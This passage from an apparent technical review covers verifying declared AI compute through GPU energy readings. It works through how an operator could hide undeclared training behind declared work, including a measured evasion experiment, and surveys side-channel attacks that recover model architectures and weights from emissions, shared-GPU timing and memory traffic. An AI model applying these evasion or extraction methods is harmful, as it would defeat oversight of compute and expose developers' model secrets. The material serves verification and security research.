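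The values matter because they determine how many bits switch. A matrix of zeros keeps the multiplier's inputs unchanged, whereas Kimpson and colleagues alternated the bit pattern 0101… with its opposite, 1010…, so that every input bit flipped on every cycle. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports power differences of up to 67% on an A100 running the same multiplication with different values. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which reviews this work, the higher-power case also ran about 4% slower, so it used about 74% more energy per operation. The review also describes a 2024 study by Gregersen and colleagues in which power changed by almost 40% while the average running time stayed the same to the microsecond, so timing the job would not have revealed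 the difference.

Memory made little difference here because a large matrix multiplication does many operations on each byte it fetches. Reading from main memory uses about a hundred times as much energy as reading from on-chip memory, so Kimpson and colleagues expect this factor to grow substantially for memory-bound work. That would include decode, which an operator serving a language model would have to declare.

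They couldn't measure the effect of voltage because their cluster didn't let them fix the clock speed. The figure of 1.5 assumes the voltage can move about 10% either way, since $(1.1/0.9)^2 \approx 1.5$. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains that users can't set a GPU's voltage directly but can choose its clock speed. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) found an effect on efficiency in newer chips too. The H100 and H200 generally did more arithmetic per joule under stricter power caps, except for the H200 at its 200 W cap.

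### Two limits on hidden work

Suppose the operator declares a workload of $C_{\text{dec}}$ operations over some period. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier has a meter it can trust and has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran in its declared number format. Without that confirmation, an operator could declare work it never ran and use all the energy for training.

The first limit on hidden work is energy. The verifier knows only that an honest operation costs between $r_{\text{lo}}$ and $r_{\text{hi}}$, and that the overhead energy lies within a range of width $\Delta E_0$. It can raise an alarm only if the GPU used more energy than the declared work could have used at its most expensive. An evader therefore does the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeps the overhead at its lowest, and spends the energy saved on hidden operations. If each of these costs at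 least $r_{\text{cov}}$, their number is at most

$$C_{\text{cov}} \le \frac{(r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}})\,C_{\text{dec}} + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{cov}}}.$$

It helps to express this as a share of the GPU's capacity, meaning the most operations it could do over the period in the declared format. If the declared work fills a share $h$ of that capacity, the energy limit becomes a straight line,

$$\beta_{\text{energy}}(h) = s\,h + b, \qquad s = \frac{r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{cov}}}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta P_0}{r_{\text{cov}}\,F_{\text{max}}},$$

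where $\Delta P_0$ is the uncertainty in overhead power and $F_{\text{max}}$ the GPU's peak rate in the declared format.

The second limit is time. The declared work occupies the GPU for at least a share $h$ of the period, leaving at most $1-h$ for anything else. If the hidden work uses a format that runs $\gamma$ times as fast, then

$$\beta_{\text{time}}(h) = (1-h)\,\gamma.$$

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the bound $\beta(h)$ is the smaller of the two. More declared work provides more energy to hide behind but leaves less time. An idle GPU has plenty of time and little cover, and a GPU whose declared work fills its entire capacity has no time at all. The operator chooses how much work to declare, so the verifier has to assume the value of $h$ that suits an evader best, which is where the two lines cross:

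$$h^* = \frac{\gamma - b}{s + \gamma}, \qquad \beta^* = \gamma\,\frac{s+b}{s+\gamma}.$$

### The worst case on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues used fp16 (16-bit floating point) for the declared work. Each operation consumed between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ, depending on the values and memory use.

To measure the energy used by hidden work, the researchers filled ten-second windows with a fixed amount of declared work and then added increasing amounts of multiplication by zeros in int8 (8-bit integers). Energy rose by 0.53 pJ for each added operation. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given a figure about 0.26 pJ higher, because it would also attribute to the hidden work energy that the GPU uses anyway. They used the lower confidence limit, 0.51 pJ, because underestimating the energy per hidden operation can only make the bound more cautious.

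The overhead ranged from 62.9 W on a cold GPU to 96.2 W just after heavy computation. Allowing for a 5% error in the readings widened this range to 41.2 W. The A100's peak rate is 312 trillion fp16 operations a second, and int8 runs at twice that rate, so $\gamma = 2$. The formulas then give

$$s = \frac{2.19 - 1.10}{0.51} \approx 2.14, \qquad b = \frac{41.2}{0.51 \times 312} \approx 0.26,$$

$$h^* = \frac{2 - 0.26}{2.14 + 2} \approx 0.42, \qquad \beta^* = 2 \times \frac{2.14 + 0.26}{2.14 + 2} \approx 1.16.$$

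In ten seconds, the GPU could do 3.12 quadrillion fp16 operations. The operator declares 42% of that, or about 1.31 quadrillion, which would use between about 1,440 and 2,870 J if run honestly. Doing the work at the low end saves 1,430 J compared with the high end, and the overhead adds another 412 J. That is enough energy for about 3.6 quadrillion hidden int8 operations, which just fit into the remaining 5.8 seconds. The hidden work is 1.16 times the GPU's fp16 capacity over the full ten seconds and nearly three times the declared work.

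Hidden work uses the least energy in int8, but Kimpson and colleagues don't think that format is workable for training a frontier model from scratch. If the hidden work also has to use fp16, each operation uses at least 0.76 pJ and runs no faster than the declared work, so $\gamma = 1$. Then $s$ is about 1.43 and $b$ about 0.17, and the worst case falls to hidden work filling 66% of capacity and declared work filling 34%. So even in the format a serious evader would probably use, a power reading can't rule out a hidden job that takes up about two-thirds of the GPU's capacity.

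### What an evader actually managed to hide

These bounds assume that one schedule can combine the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues don't show that any schedule can, so 1.16 is an upper bound on what an evader could hide, and the true maximum may be lower.

One experiment measured how much computation an evader can hide in practice, using pairs of ten-second runs on an A100. In the honest run, the GPU did the declared fp16 multiplications on values that take more energy to multiply, then sat idle. In the dishonest run, it did the same number of multiplications on values that take less energy and used the saved energy for hidden int8 work. The hidden work counted as undetected if the dishonest run used less energy than the average honest run plus three standard deviations.

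| Share of capacity declared | Share of capacity hidden |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 |
| 15% | 0.29 |
| 21.6% | 0.41 |

In the first pair, the dishonest run used less energy on average than the honest one (1,279 J versus 1,291 J), although it included 35,000 extra matrix multiplications. In the last pair, the highest-energy dishonest run stayed under the threshold by only 0.86% of the honest average.

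The results fit the energy argument. Each declared operation used 1.84 pJ in the honest runs and 0.82 pJ in the dishonest ones, while each hidden operation used 0.54 pJ. With declared work at 21.6% of capacity, the energy saved is enough for hidden work equal to $0.216 \times (1.84 - 0.82)/0.54 \approx 0.41$ of capacity. The bound allows 0.72 at the same point. Most of the difference comes from the bound's overhead term of 0.26, little of which was apparently used in these runs.

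The experiment stopped there partly because real multiplications run below the published peak rate, so with more than about 24% of capacity declared, the dishonest run no longer fitted into ten seconds. An operator with faster code might hide more than 0.41. The worst case for this GPU is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, if the measured ranges are right.

### What each extra check buys

The verifier can lower the bound by learning more about the declared work or by assuming more about the evader. Each row of the table adds one condition to those in the rows above it.

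| Condition | What it requires | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared format | A way to check the declaration, such as re-running samples of it | 1.16 |
| The verifier knows the GPU's clock speed and memory use | Trusted clock readings, locked clocks or an external sensor | not calculated |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work and measures its energy | The code, weights and inputs, and similar GPUs at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
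| Hidden work costs as much as a real language model's layers | An assumption about the evader | 0.071 |
| The GPU is never in a cold idle state | An assumption about the overhead | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work shows the verifier how much energy it should have used, so the operator can no longer claim that low-energy work used a lot. The range between $r_{\text{lo}}$ and $r_{\text{hi}}$ shrinks to the difference in energy use between the verifier's GPUs and the operator's. Energy measurements on three more A100s of the same type agreed to within 2–3%. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a gap of 0.05 pJ, which gives a worst case of 0.34. With the 0.2 pJ gap they suggest for chips from different manufacturers, the worst case is about 0.54.

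This works only if the verifier runs the job at the clock speed the operator used. Otherwise the operator can run the declared work at a more efficient setting, and the worst case stays around 1, so re-running the work achieves almost nothing. No verifier can currently observe the clock reliably. The GPU could sign its clock readings, the operator could agree to lock the clocks, or an antenna beside the rack might detect the clock from its radio emissions. Kimpson and colleagues say none of these methods is ready for use.

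Re-running work also requires a lot of trust. Scher and Thiergart describe a process in which the operator reports enough detail about a job for a mutually trusted data centre to repeat it. Ideally, that centre would reveal only whether the result matched. But the job contains the model's weights and architecture, which are among a company's most valuable secrets, so both sides would have to trust the centre not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart think this could require new hardware or very strict security.

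*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a way to check declarations against a cluster's network traffic. The verifier stores hashes of the traffic and later picks one. The operator must then supply the prompts and outputs that let a separate facility reproduce that traffic exactly. If enough of these checks succeed, the operator would have had no time or free capacity for hidden work. This is the time limit from the formula, so the method is strongest when declared work nearly fills the GPUs. Training like Kimpson's co-located runs could still fit into spare serving capacity.

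The next condition, that the hidden computation does useful work, needs no access. The 0.51 pJ operations don't meet it because they multiply zeros, so Kimpson and colleagues also measured useful operations. They converted one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, mostly to int8 and ran it on real text. Operations in the two versions they tested used 2.54 and 3.21 pJ each. Using the lower confidence limit of 2.53 pJ cuts the worst case almost fivefold, from 0.34 to 0.071.

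Even without re-running or clock readings, this assumption lowers the worst case from 1.16 to about 0.40 when I put 2.53 pJ into the formula for the first row of the table.

The order of the rows therefore affects both how useful access appears and how to interpret the schedule that hid 0.41 of capacity. Its hidden operations used 0.54 pJ each, about the same as multiplying zeros, so they probably computed nothing useful. At 2.53 pJ each, the same saved energy would have been enough for only about 0.09 of capacity, though a schedule with more declared work could save more energy.

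Kimpson and colleagues stress that the 2.53 pJ figure comes from a case study and that other useful work might use less energy. They did not measure a training step.

The last condition rules out the coldest idle state, because a GPU that is busy throughout the period can't be cold. This narrows the uncertainty in overhead from 41.2 W to 31.3 W. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining bound of 0.059. A trusted reading of the overhead would halve the bound again, to 0.030.

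### From one GPU to a data centre

The main measurements come from the built-in energy counter of a single A100, with some checks on six other A100s. Kimpson and colleagues trusted the counter's readings, which a verifier couldn't do because the operator controls the software that reports them. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the counter on this GPU, so they took the 5% tolerance from documentation for much older models. *Part-time Power Measurements* found that the power sensors on the A100 and H100 sample only 25% of the running time, and it is unclear whether the energy counter has the same gap. A meter on the power cable would avoid the gap but would also measure power supply losses and possibly cooling, which would widen the overhead range and raise the bound on hidden computation.

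The missing voltage measurement matters more. If a higher voltage raised the top of the honest range by half, from 2.19 to about 3.3 pJ, the formula would give a worst case of about 1.4 instead of 1.16. Voltage might also reduce the energy that hidden work uses, which would raise the worst case further.

Some of the simplifications favour the evader. The bound uses only the total energy over the period, not how power changes from moment to moment. Real GPUs can't change their power or clock speed arbitrarily fast, so a verifier who modelled this could probably rule out some schedules. A rhythm like the one Kimpson and colleagues looked for at facility level could also show that hidden work is training, even if the energy total doesn't show how much there is.

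Suppose the bound for one A100 applied to every GPU in a cluster. To hide 10²⁶ operations over 100 days, an operator would need about 56,000 A100s if the bound were 0.66 of capacity, 90,000 if it were 0.41, or 630,000 if it were 0.059. Newer chips are faster, so an operator would need fewer of them. Companies already build clusters of 56,000 GPUs, so a bound of 0.66 would not rule out a very large hidden run.

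It is not clear that the bound can be multiplied in this way, because an operator with many GPUs can also choose which GPU does which work. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. The first server's power readings are consistent with either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second's with either 200 of job A or 100 of job B. The operator claims the smaller option on each server, which adds up to 100 operations of each job. It actually ran the larger option on each, which adds up to 200 of each job, so half of its computation is hidden. The verifier could counter this by accepting only claims in which the servers are used efficiently, since an honest operator would have assigned the jobs the other way round.

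Baker and colleagues also suggest a method that doesn't use energy. The verifier counts the hours for which the GPUs were active and compares them with the hours the declared work should have taken,

$$\text{hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilisation}}.$$

The difficulty is choosing the utilisation, the share of the peak rate that the job achieves. Training commonly reaches about 50%. If the verifier assumes 50% and the operator achieves 60%, the declared work takes a sixth less time than the verifier expects, and the operator can use that time for undeclared work. If the verifier assumes a higher figure to be safe, an honest operator with slower code can't account for all its hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an operator speed up its code, or watch for changes in the GPUs' power patterns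 that would reveal a more efficient method.

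## Recovering a network's architecture from magnetic and electromagnetic emissions

An energy reading shows little about which network a GPU is running because it adds up the energy of all the operations. A faster recording separates the operations, and researchers have recovered networks' layers from such recordings of the magnetic field around a power cable and of the radio waves a GPU emits. These attacks need only a nearby sensor, while other attacks on architecture run software on the same machine as the network.

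### From a trace to a list of layers

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, call each operation a step. In an image classifier, the steps that take the most time are convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. Lighter steps run between them, such as activations, which apply a simple function to every value. The GPU finishes each step before starting the next and idles briefly in between. The signal drops sharply during each pause, and these drops mark where to divide the recording into steps.

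The next task is to label the steps. Maia and colleagues trained a classifier on recordings of networks they had run themselves, so they knew which step had produced each part of the signal. The classifier uses the samples before and after the one it is labelling, which helps because some orders of steps are much more common than others. For example, an activation often follows a convolution. The software then cleans up the labels by merging neighbouring steps of the same type and removing any activation that seems larger than the convolution before it.

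A layer's size is harder to work out. Larger layers take longer, but layers of many different shapes can take the same time. A convolution that produces $A$ values with a $k \times k$ kernel from $c$ input channels (separate planes of the image data) needs about $A k^2 c$ multiplications. The activation after it processes each of the $A$ values once, so its duration suggests $A$, and comparing the two durations suggests $k^2 c$. If that came to 576 and the previous layer had 64 output channels, the kernel would be 3 × 3. Durations on a real GPU aren't exactly proportional to the work, so Maia and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate each setting from a layer's main step and the step that follows it.

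Finally, the estimates have to describe a network that could exist. The output of a convolution has width

$$s_{\text{out}} = \left\lfloor \frac{s_{\text{in}} + 2\beta - \gamma(k-1) - 1}{\alpha} + 1 \right\rfloor,$$

where $s_{\text{in}}$ is the input width, $\alpha$ the distance the kernel moves each time, $\beta$ the width of the border added to the image, and $\gamma$ the spacing between the points the kernel reads. An image 224 pixels wide with $k = 7$, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 1$ gives an output 112 wide. A kernel of 5 would give 113, so if the next layer takes an input 112 wide, either the 5 or one of the other settings is wrong.

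The software looks for whole numbers $x_i$ that obey all such rules and lie as close as possible to the separate estimates $x_i^*$, by minimising

$$\sum_i (x_i - x_i^*)^2.$$

Suppose the estimates are 61 output channels for one layer and 67 input channels for the next. The true counts must be equal, and the closest value to both estimates is 64.

### Small networks on an opened chip

In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues first targeted the ATmega328P, an 8-bit microcontroller, a small processor for embedded devices that is much simpler than a GPU. They opened the chip's package and held an electromagnetic probe close to it while it ran multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron takes in all the outputs of the previous layer.

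A microcontroller does one multiplication after another, so a recording of its emissions shows each neuron's work separately. The simplest of three example networks had six neurons in its hidden layer, which could be counted by eye, and the deepest had three hidden layers of six, five and five neurons. The activation function could be identified from its timing. ReLU took about 6 microseconds on average, while sigmoid took 189, tanh 185 and softmax 814. Sigmoid and tanh have similar averages, but they can be told apart because their times vary with the input in different ways.

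The boundaries between layers were harder to find, because every layer consists of the same operations. Batina and colleagues could see only faint signs of the boundaries in the recordings, so they tested statistically whether a neuron's multiplications used the network's inputs or the outputs of the neurons before it. The same kind of test recovered the weights, with errors below about 0.01.

The observer had to know the inputs, and the chip had no protection against such measurements. Batina and colleagues also applied the method to an ARM Cortex-M3, a more modern microcontroller with noisier signals. They argue that the effort grows in proportion to the network's size. However, a GPU does thousands of operations at once, so the neurons don't appear one by one in its emissions.

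### The magnetic field of a GPU's cable

Maia and colleagues looked for whole steps in the computation rather than single neurons. They placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable and took about 47,000 readings a second. They say a lower rate would miss short events such as small activations. Gargiulo and Kulp could still recognise training from a probe on the same kind of cable after reducing their rate to a similar 38,000 readings a second.

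The classifier was trained on 500 networks and tested on 64 others, most of them randomly generated, with up to 514 steps each. On an NVIDIA Titan V, it labelled 96.8% of samples correctly, but about three-quarters of the samples came from convolutions, which are long and easy to recognise. The F1 score was 0.99 for convolutions but only 0.59 for the sigmoid and 0.50 for average pooling, a short step that shrinks the image.

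The normalised Levenshtein distance is a better measure of the result. It counts the steps one would have to add, remove or relabel to correct the recovered list, and divides by the number of steps in the true network, so 0 is a perfect match. The method recovered the sequence of steps exactly for 40 of the 64 networks, and the average distance over all 64 was 0.118. The other 24 so averaged about 0.31, or roughly three corrections for every ten steps.

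Estimates of individual convolutional layers' settings, such as kernel size, averaged 96–97% accuracy across 1,804 layers. Maia and colleagues also rebuilt seven well-known networks from their signals and trained the copies on a standard set of small images. The copies, including that of the 101-layer ResNet-101, performed about as well as the originals. However, networks with different structures can perform equally well, so this doesn't show that the copies were exact. Copies of AlexNet, an early image classifier, scored 85.0–85.3% when reconstructed from four different GPUs, compared with 81.7% for the original, so they probably differed from it in some consistent way.

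The observer must know the input size in advance and gets the best results when the training recordings use the same GPU model and software versions as the target. According to the 2021 version of *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, the observer can recover the sequence of steps without knowing the batch size, as long as the batch is large enough to produce a clear signal. But the 2022 version lists both the input dimension and the batch size as known. Both matter for estimating layer sizes, because a small layer working on many images can take as long as a large layer working on few.

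The classifier can work on a GPU it wasn't trained on. When Maia and colleagues trained it on one GTX 1080 and tested it on another in a different computer, the average F1 was 0.945, compared with 0.966 for the Titan V. They also trained it on five of six GPU models and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. This worked well when the training GPUs included a similar model, and poorly for an old GPU such as the GTX 960.

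### Choosing from a list of known networks

Recovery is easier if the observer only has to choose an architecture from a list. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues recorded electromagnetic emissions from an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer for running AI outside data centres, while it ran each of 15 popular image classifiers with 2.5 to 43.3 million parameters. They then trained a small neural network to tell which classifier was running, and it was right on 99% of 900 test recordings. The observer needs only one recording to identify a model and doesn't have to open the chip.

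Some of the classifiers belong to the same family and produce similar patterns, but the larger ones take longer to run, so timing alone often distinguishes them. The test networks had the same architectures as the training networks but different random weights, and the change in weights had little effect on the signal. A physical recording could therefore probably identify which published design a developer had used without showing how the developer had trained it.

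Horváth and colleagues tested the method under favourable conditions. They used the same Jetson Nano for training and testing, slowed its GPU to 76 MHz, processed one small image at a time, and had the board signal when each run was about to start. The method also depends on the version of NVIDIA's software that runs the network, and it fails on networks that aren't on the list. Horváth and colleagues think the list could be extended, or that an observer could learn to recognise individual layers, but they demonstrated layer recognition only on networks of two or three layers.

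### Recovery from several metres away

The magnetic field of a cable fades within centimetres, but the radio waves from a GPU's memory clock and voltage regulators travel much further. Xiao, Feng and colleagues used these waves to recover architectures from across a room in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented at a security conference in February 2026. Reading and writing memory makes the strength of the waves vary in a pattern that depends on the layer that is running.

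Xiao and colleagues tested five consumer GPUs, the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. Their 2,820 networks included image classifiers, recurrent networks and transformers, the type of network behind language models. They kept 260 networks for testing. The observer wasn't told a network's type, input size or batch size, but the network could contain only kinds of layers that appeared in the training data.

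Labelled radio recordings are slow to collect, but a profiling program can record and label memory activity automatically. The researchers therefore first trained their software on memory recordings from 2,300 networks, then adjusted it using radio recordings from another 260. This raised the share of time steps labelled correctly from 92.5% to 97.6%.

The software estimated 94.0% of layer settings correctly, including kernel sizes and the widths of transformer layers. The average normalised Levenshtein distance was 0.14, or about one correction for every seven steps. BERT, a language model that processes text without generating it, was relatively easy, averaging 0.093 across several variants, while ResNet-101 was harder, at 0.20. Maia and colleagues' method averaged 0.49 when Xiao and colleagues trained it on the same signals, but it was designed for a clean signal from a cable.

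The table shows accuracy under different conditions. The rows for distance, walls and Wi-Fi come from tests of 100 networks on an RTX 3060 Ti. The rows for other GPU models are averages over all the relevant pairs.

| Condition | Time steps labelled correctly | Layer settings estimated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line of sight | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Concrete wall in between | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi router one metre from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
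| Five metres away | about 87% | 81.7% |
| Seven metres away | 42.3% | not stated |
| Trained on another GPU of the same generation | 86–92% | 80–84% |
| Trained on a GPU of another generation | 70.5% | 68% |
| Trained on PyTorch, tested on TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |

The observer can therefore be in the next room, but needs to know or guess what hardware and software the target uses. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common neural network libraries, carry out the same layer differently. Training on recordings from both libraries restored accuracy to about 95%. An observer could prepare for several GPU models in the same way, which seems feasible for a handful of consumer cards.

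Xiao and colleagues say their method works up to six metres, and a preliminary test with a dish antenna succeeded from more than ten metres. But they recorded one desktop computer at a time. In a data centre, many identical GPUs would radiate at similar frequencies inside metal racks, and their signals would be much harder to separate.

As defences, they suggest jamming the signal with radio noise, which could also disrupt Wi-Fi, or running dummy networks on the GPU alongside the real one, which slows the real one down. The dummy networks would also disturb the readings of a sensor on the power cable, and they resemble the decoy inference that operators could use to disguise training.

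All of these groups recorded emissions during inference. A training run goes through the layers forwards and then backwards, so in principle the layer sequence could be recovered from it twice, but none of the groups tested whether their methods could use the backward pass.

### Why large language models are a different target

An image classifier's layers vary a lot, so its architecture involves many choices. Xiao and colleagues calculate that with five layer types, there are about $10^{70}$ ways to arrange a network of 100 layers, before considering layer sizes. Most large language models repeat one block, an attention operation followed by a feed-forward network, dozens of times. An observer who knows this mainly has to work out one block and count the repeats. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, repeats its block 32 times for every token it generates, so the observer can measure the same structure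 many times.

The repetition also makes a missed layer harder to detect. In an image classifier, a missing layer may leave sizes that don't fit together, and the software can correct the mistake. In a language model, every block's output has the same size as its input, so if the observer counts 31 blocks instead of 32, the result is still a valid network.

Large models are also often split over several GPUs. If each GPU holds some of the blocks, a sensor near one GPU can't count the blocks on the others. If each GPU holds a slice of every block, the durations reflect the size of the slice. Xiao and colleagues suggest using one antenna per GPU, but leave this to future work.

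Batching makes a model's size ambiguous because each pass takes longer when a server is handling more requests or longer conversations. A slow pass could mean a large model with few requests or a smaller model with many. To tell these apart, the observer would have to know the number of requests or measure how the timing changed with that number.

Many companies use models with public architectures, so an observer only has to pick the right one from a list, as on the Jetson Nano. Some of these models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, are very alike, which makes them harder to tell apart. A list also can't help with a company's own unpublished design, which is what a thief would most want to learn.

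There is little evidence on large language models. Xiao and colleagues measured accuracy on BERT and on randomly generated transformers, but for models that generate text they show only example recordings, labelled ChatGPT and Llama. The ChatGPT recording presumably came from an openly available GPT model, because OpenAI does not release ChatGPT's weights. The recordings show repeating patterns of attention and feed-forward operations, but Xiao and colleagues don't report how often their software recovered the architecture of a text-generating model.

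*Kraken* (Horváth, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a GPU's emissions leak a model's weights, and it assumes that the observer already knows the architecture. The scenario is a company that fine-tunes an open model with LoRA, so only a small set of added weights is secret.

Horváth and colleagues first placed a probe directly over the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a newer relative of the Jetson Nano, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. They chose the inputs so that only one unknown weight mattered at a time. They say this wouldn't work on a language model, because it converts its input to fixed vectors before the first multiplication.

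Horváth and colleagues recorded radio emissions from an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, through a sheet of glass with an antenna up to one metre away. They assumed that seven of the eight weights in a group were known and tried to identify the eighth from 5,106 candidates. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one of the three weight matrices, and fifth and twelfth for the others. They call this a proof of concept that isn't practical yet. Extracting all of the model's roughly one billion weights would take far more work than identifying its architecture. They also note that metal shielding would stop the leak at a distance, but wouldn't stop someone with a probe against the chip.

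### What else the emissions show

The same recordings of Llama 3.2 1B show how the model is being used. *Kraken* includes recordings with one to five clearly visible passes, one for each generated token. The first pass took longer than the rest, as expected from prefill. Larger batches lengthened each pass, though not in proportion. An observer could therefore estimate the length of a reply without knowing its content, at least on a GPU that handles one batch at a time.

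A network's inputs can leak too, at least on simple hardware. Batina and colleagues report that once they knew a small network's architecture and weights, they could recover its inputs from a single measurement. If the network were processing medical records, such measurements would expose patient data as well as the network's design.

Mixture-of-experts models may also leak content through their routing. In each layer, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. The choice depends on the text, so anyone who learns which experts ran also learns something about what the model was reading or writing. Ding and colleagues (2025) and Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) have studied what this routing reveals.

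The choice of experts for a token could reveal a lot about that token. If each layer uses 4 of 32 experts, there are 35,960 possible choices, so one layer's choice carries up to about 15 bits of information. Picking one token, or word fragment, from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits. The choices in several layers could in principle be enough to identify the token, although in practice some choices are much more common than others, so each carries less information.

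A sensor outside the chip would struggle to read the router's choices directly, because the experts in a layer usually have the same shape and take about equally long to run. If the GPU runs the experts in a fixed order, however, the time it spends on each one depends on how many tokens the router sent there. With hundreds of requests in a batch, these times would reflect only the combined routing of all their tokens. With a single request, the GPU skips most of the experts, and the pattern of gaps might show which ones it used.

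## Recovering a network's architecture from shared hardware and software counters

A machine's own hardware and software can reveal how a network is built, even without a sensor near the GPU. A program that shares the GPU can measure how much another program slows it down. Someone with physical access can record the traffic to the GPU's memory, and on many machines any user can read the power draw. Rahman and Tajdari use some of these readings to detect training, so a verifier who collects them might also learn about the operator's designs.

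### Programs that share a GPU

Cloud providers can let several customers' programs run on one GPU. A spy program can't read another program's memory, but it competes with that program for the same caches and arithmetic units.

Attacks through shared hardware can be very precise on ordinary processors. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes Cache Telepathy, an attack that uses the shared cache to detect when the victim calls certain routines in a matrix multiplication library. The pattern of calls reveals the sizes of the matrices, which limit the possible layer sizes. For the image classifier VGG-16, this cut the number of possible architectures from 5.4 trillion to 16.

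A GPU runs thousands of threads that share small caches, so a spy can't easily tell which thread caused a particular cache miss. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) used total counts instead. Its spy launched hundreds of short GPU programs in a row, which kept the caches, memory and arithmetic units busy, and read its own performance counters after each one. The victim's activity changed these counts, for example by causing extra cache misses.

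Naghibijouybari and colleagues attacked a benchmark program that runs backpropagation on a small network. They varied the input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons and made ten recordings at each size. Their best classifier identified the size with an F1 score of 86.6%. The result is modest because the attack recovered only the input layer size, and the type of program was already known.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues recovered more in *Leaky DNN* (2020). According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), they studied virtual machines that take turns on one GPU in short time slices. Switching between programs adds overhead that shows up in the performance counters, and they used this to infer a network's layers and their settings. The overhead presumably depends on which layer was running, since a layer that fills the caches leaves the spy program with more data to reload.

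Both attacks rely on performance counters, which are now harder to read. After the 2018 study, NVIDIA told Naghibijouybari and colleagues that it would let administrators block ordinary programs from using the counters. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) reports that on newer GPUs the counters are often disabled or need administrator rights.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, avoided the counters and used only a timer that any GPU program can call. By default, programs on an NVIDIA GPU take turns, and no turn can exceed a fixed length. The spy runs an empty loop that is slightly too long for one turn. It starts the timer, uses up its turn, waits while the victim runs, and then finishes the loop and stops the timer. If the loop takes $\ell$ on its own and the timer shows $t$, the victim's turn lasted about

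$$v \approx t - \ell.$$

Thousands of repetitions give a record of how long the victim's turns lasted, and the pattern differs between networks. For example, VGG-13 has two more layers than VGG-11, and its repeating pattern was longer.

Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on these patterns to identify which of 20 image-classification networks a victim was training. The studies of emissions recorded inference instead. The classifier's F1 score averaged 94.4% on three consumer GPUs. It was nearly the same whether the victim trained on the images used in the attacker's recordings (94.8%) or on other images (94.0%), so the patterns seem to depend more on the network than on the data.

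Other programs on the GPU made recognition harder. The F1 score was about 86% when the same number of background programs ran during the attack as during preparation. It fell to 50% when one background program ran during preparation and three ran during the attack.

A similar attack works between GPUs. In *NVBleed* (2025), a spy monitored one of the NVLink connections between GPUs while a victim trained a network on several of them, and identified which of ten networks it was from the effect of the victim's traffic. Five of the ten were very simple, and all of them trained on small images of handwritten digits.

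These attacks are a limited threat to large training runs, because a company that trains a large model usually has the GPUs to itself. But a verifier could end up in the spy's position, because the timing puzzles that Monfared and colleagues proposed run on the same GPU as the operator's work. A verifier who ran fast puzzles often enough might learn something about the network, though nobody has tested this.

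### The memory bus

An attacker with physical access to the hardware doesn't need to run anything on the GPU. *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues) considers an attacker who buys one copy of a device, such as a car's self-driving computer, to recover the neural network that all the copies run. The attacker records the traffic between the GPU and its memory chips, as well as the messages that mark when each GPU program starts and ends.

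Each program then has a duration, an amount of data read and an amount written, which are clues to the type of layer. An activation reads and writes about the same amount because it changes each value separately. Pooling writes less than it reads, and a convolution also reads its weights.

The hints are not enough to label the programs one at a time, because NVIDIA's library may compute convolutions in different ways within the same network, and one layer can launch several programs. Hu and colleagues therefore used a neural network to translate the whole sequence of measurements into a sequence of layers. Like Maia and colleagues' classifier, it uses the context of each measurement.

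The memory addresses then show how the layers connect. If one program writes to an address and a later one reads from it, the output of the first is an input of the second. Hu and colleagues used the addresses to reconstruct networks with branches and shortcuts. They could reconstruct only simple chains from just the durations and amounts of data, which an attacker might get from electromagnetic emissions. Encrypting the data would not prevent this, because the method uses only the addresses.

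They report that the recovered networks differed very little from the originals. To test whether the recovered architecture would help an attacker, they made slightly altered images that fool a copy of the network and tried them on the original. The images fooled the original 75.9% of the time when the copy had the recovered architecture, compared with 14.6–25.5% without it.

The attack is easier on a graphics card than on a data-centre GPU. A graphics card's memory chips are separate parts on the circuit board, so an attacker can reach the wires between them and the GPU. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 have their memory inside the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package first.

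### Power and temperature readings

Software can read the GPU's power sensor without a shared program or exposed wires. *A New Foe in GPUs* (2021) reports that an attacker who shares a GPU with a neural network can learn a few of the network's core parameters this way. Kimpson and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Gao and colleagues that used power or energy counters.

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their study as the first to use a GPU's power and temperature readings against transformers. They took seven readings a second with nvidia-smi, a command-line tool built on NVML.

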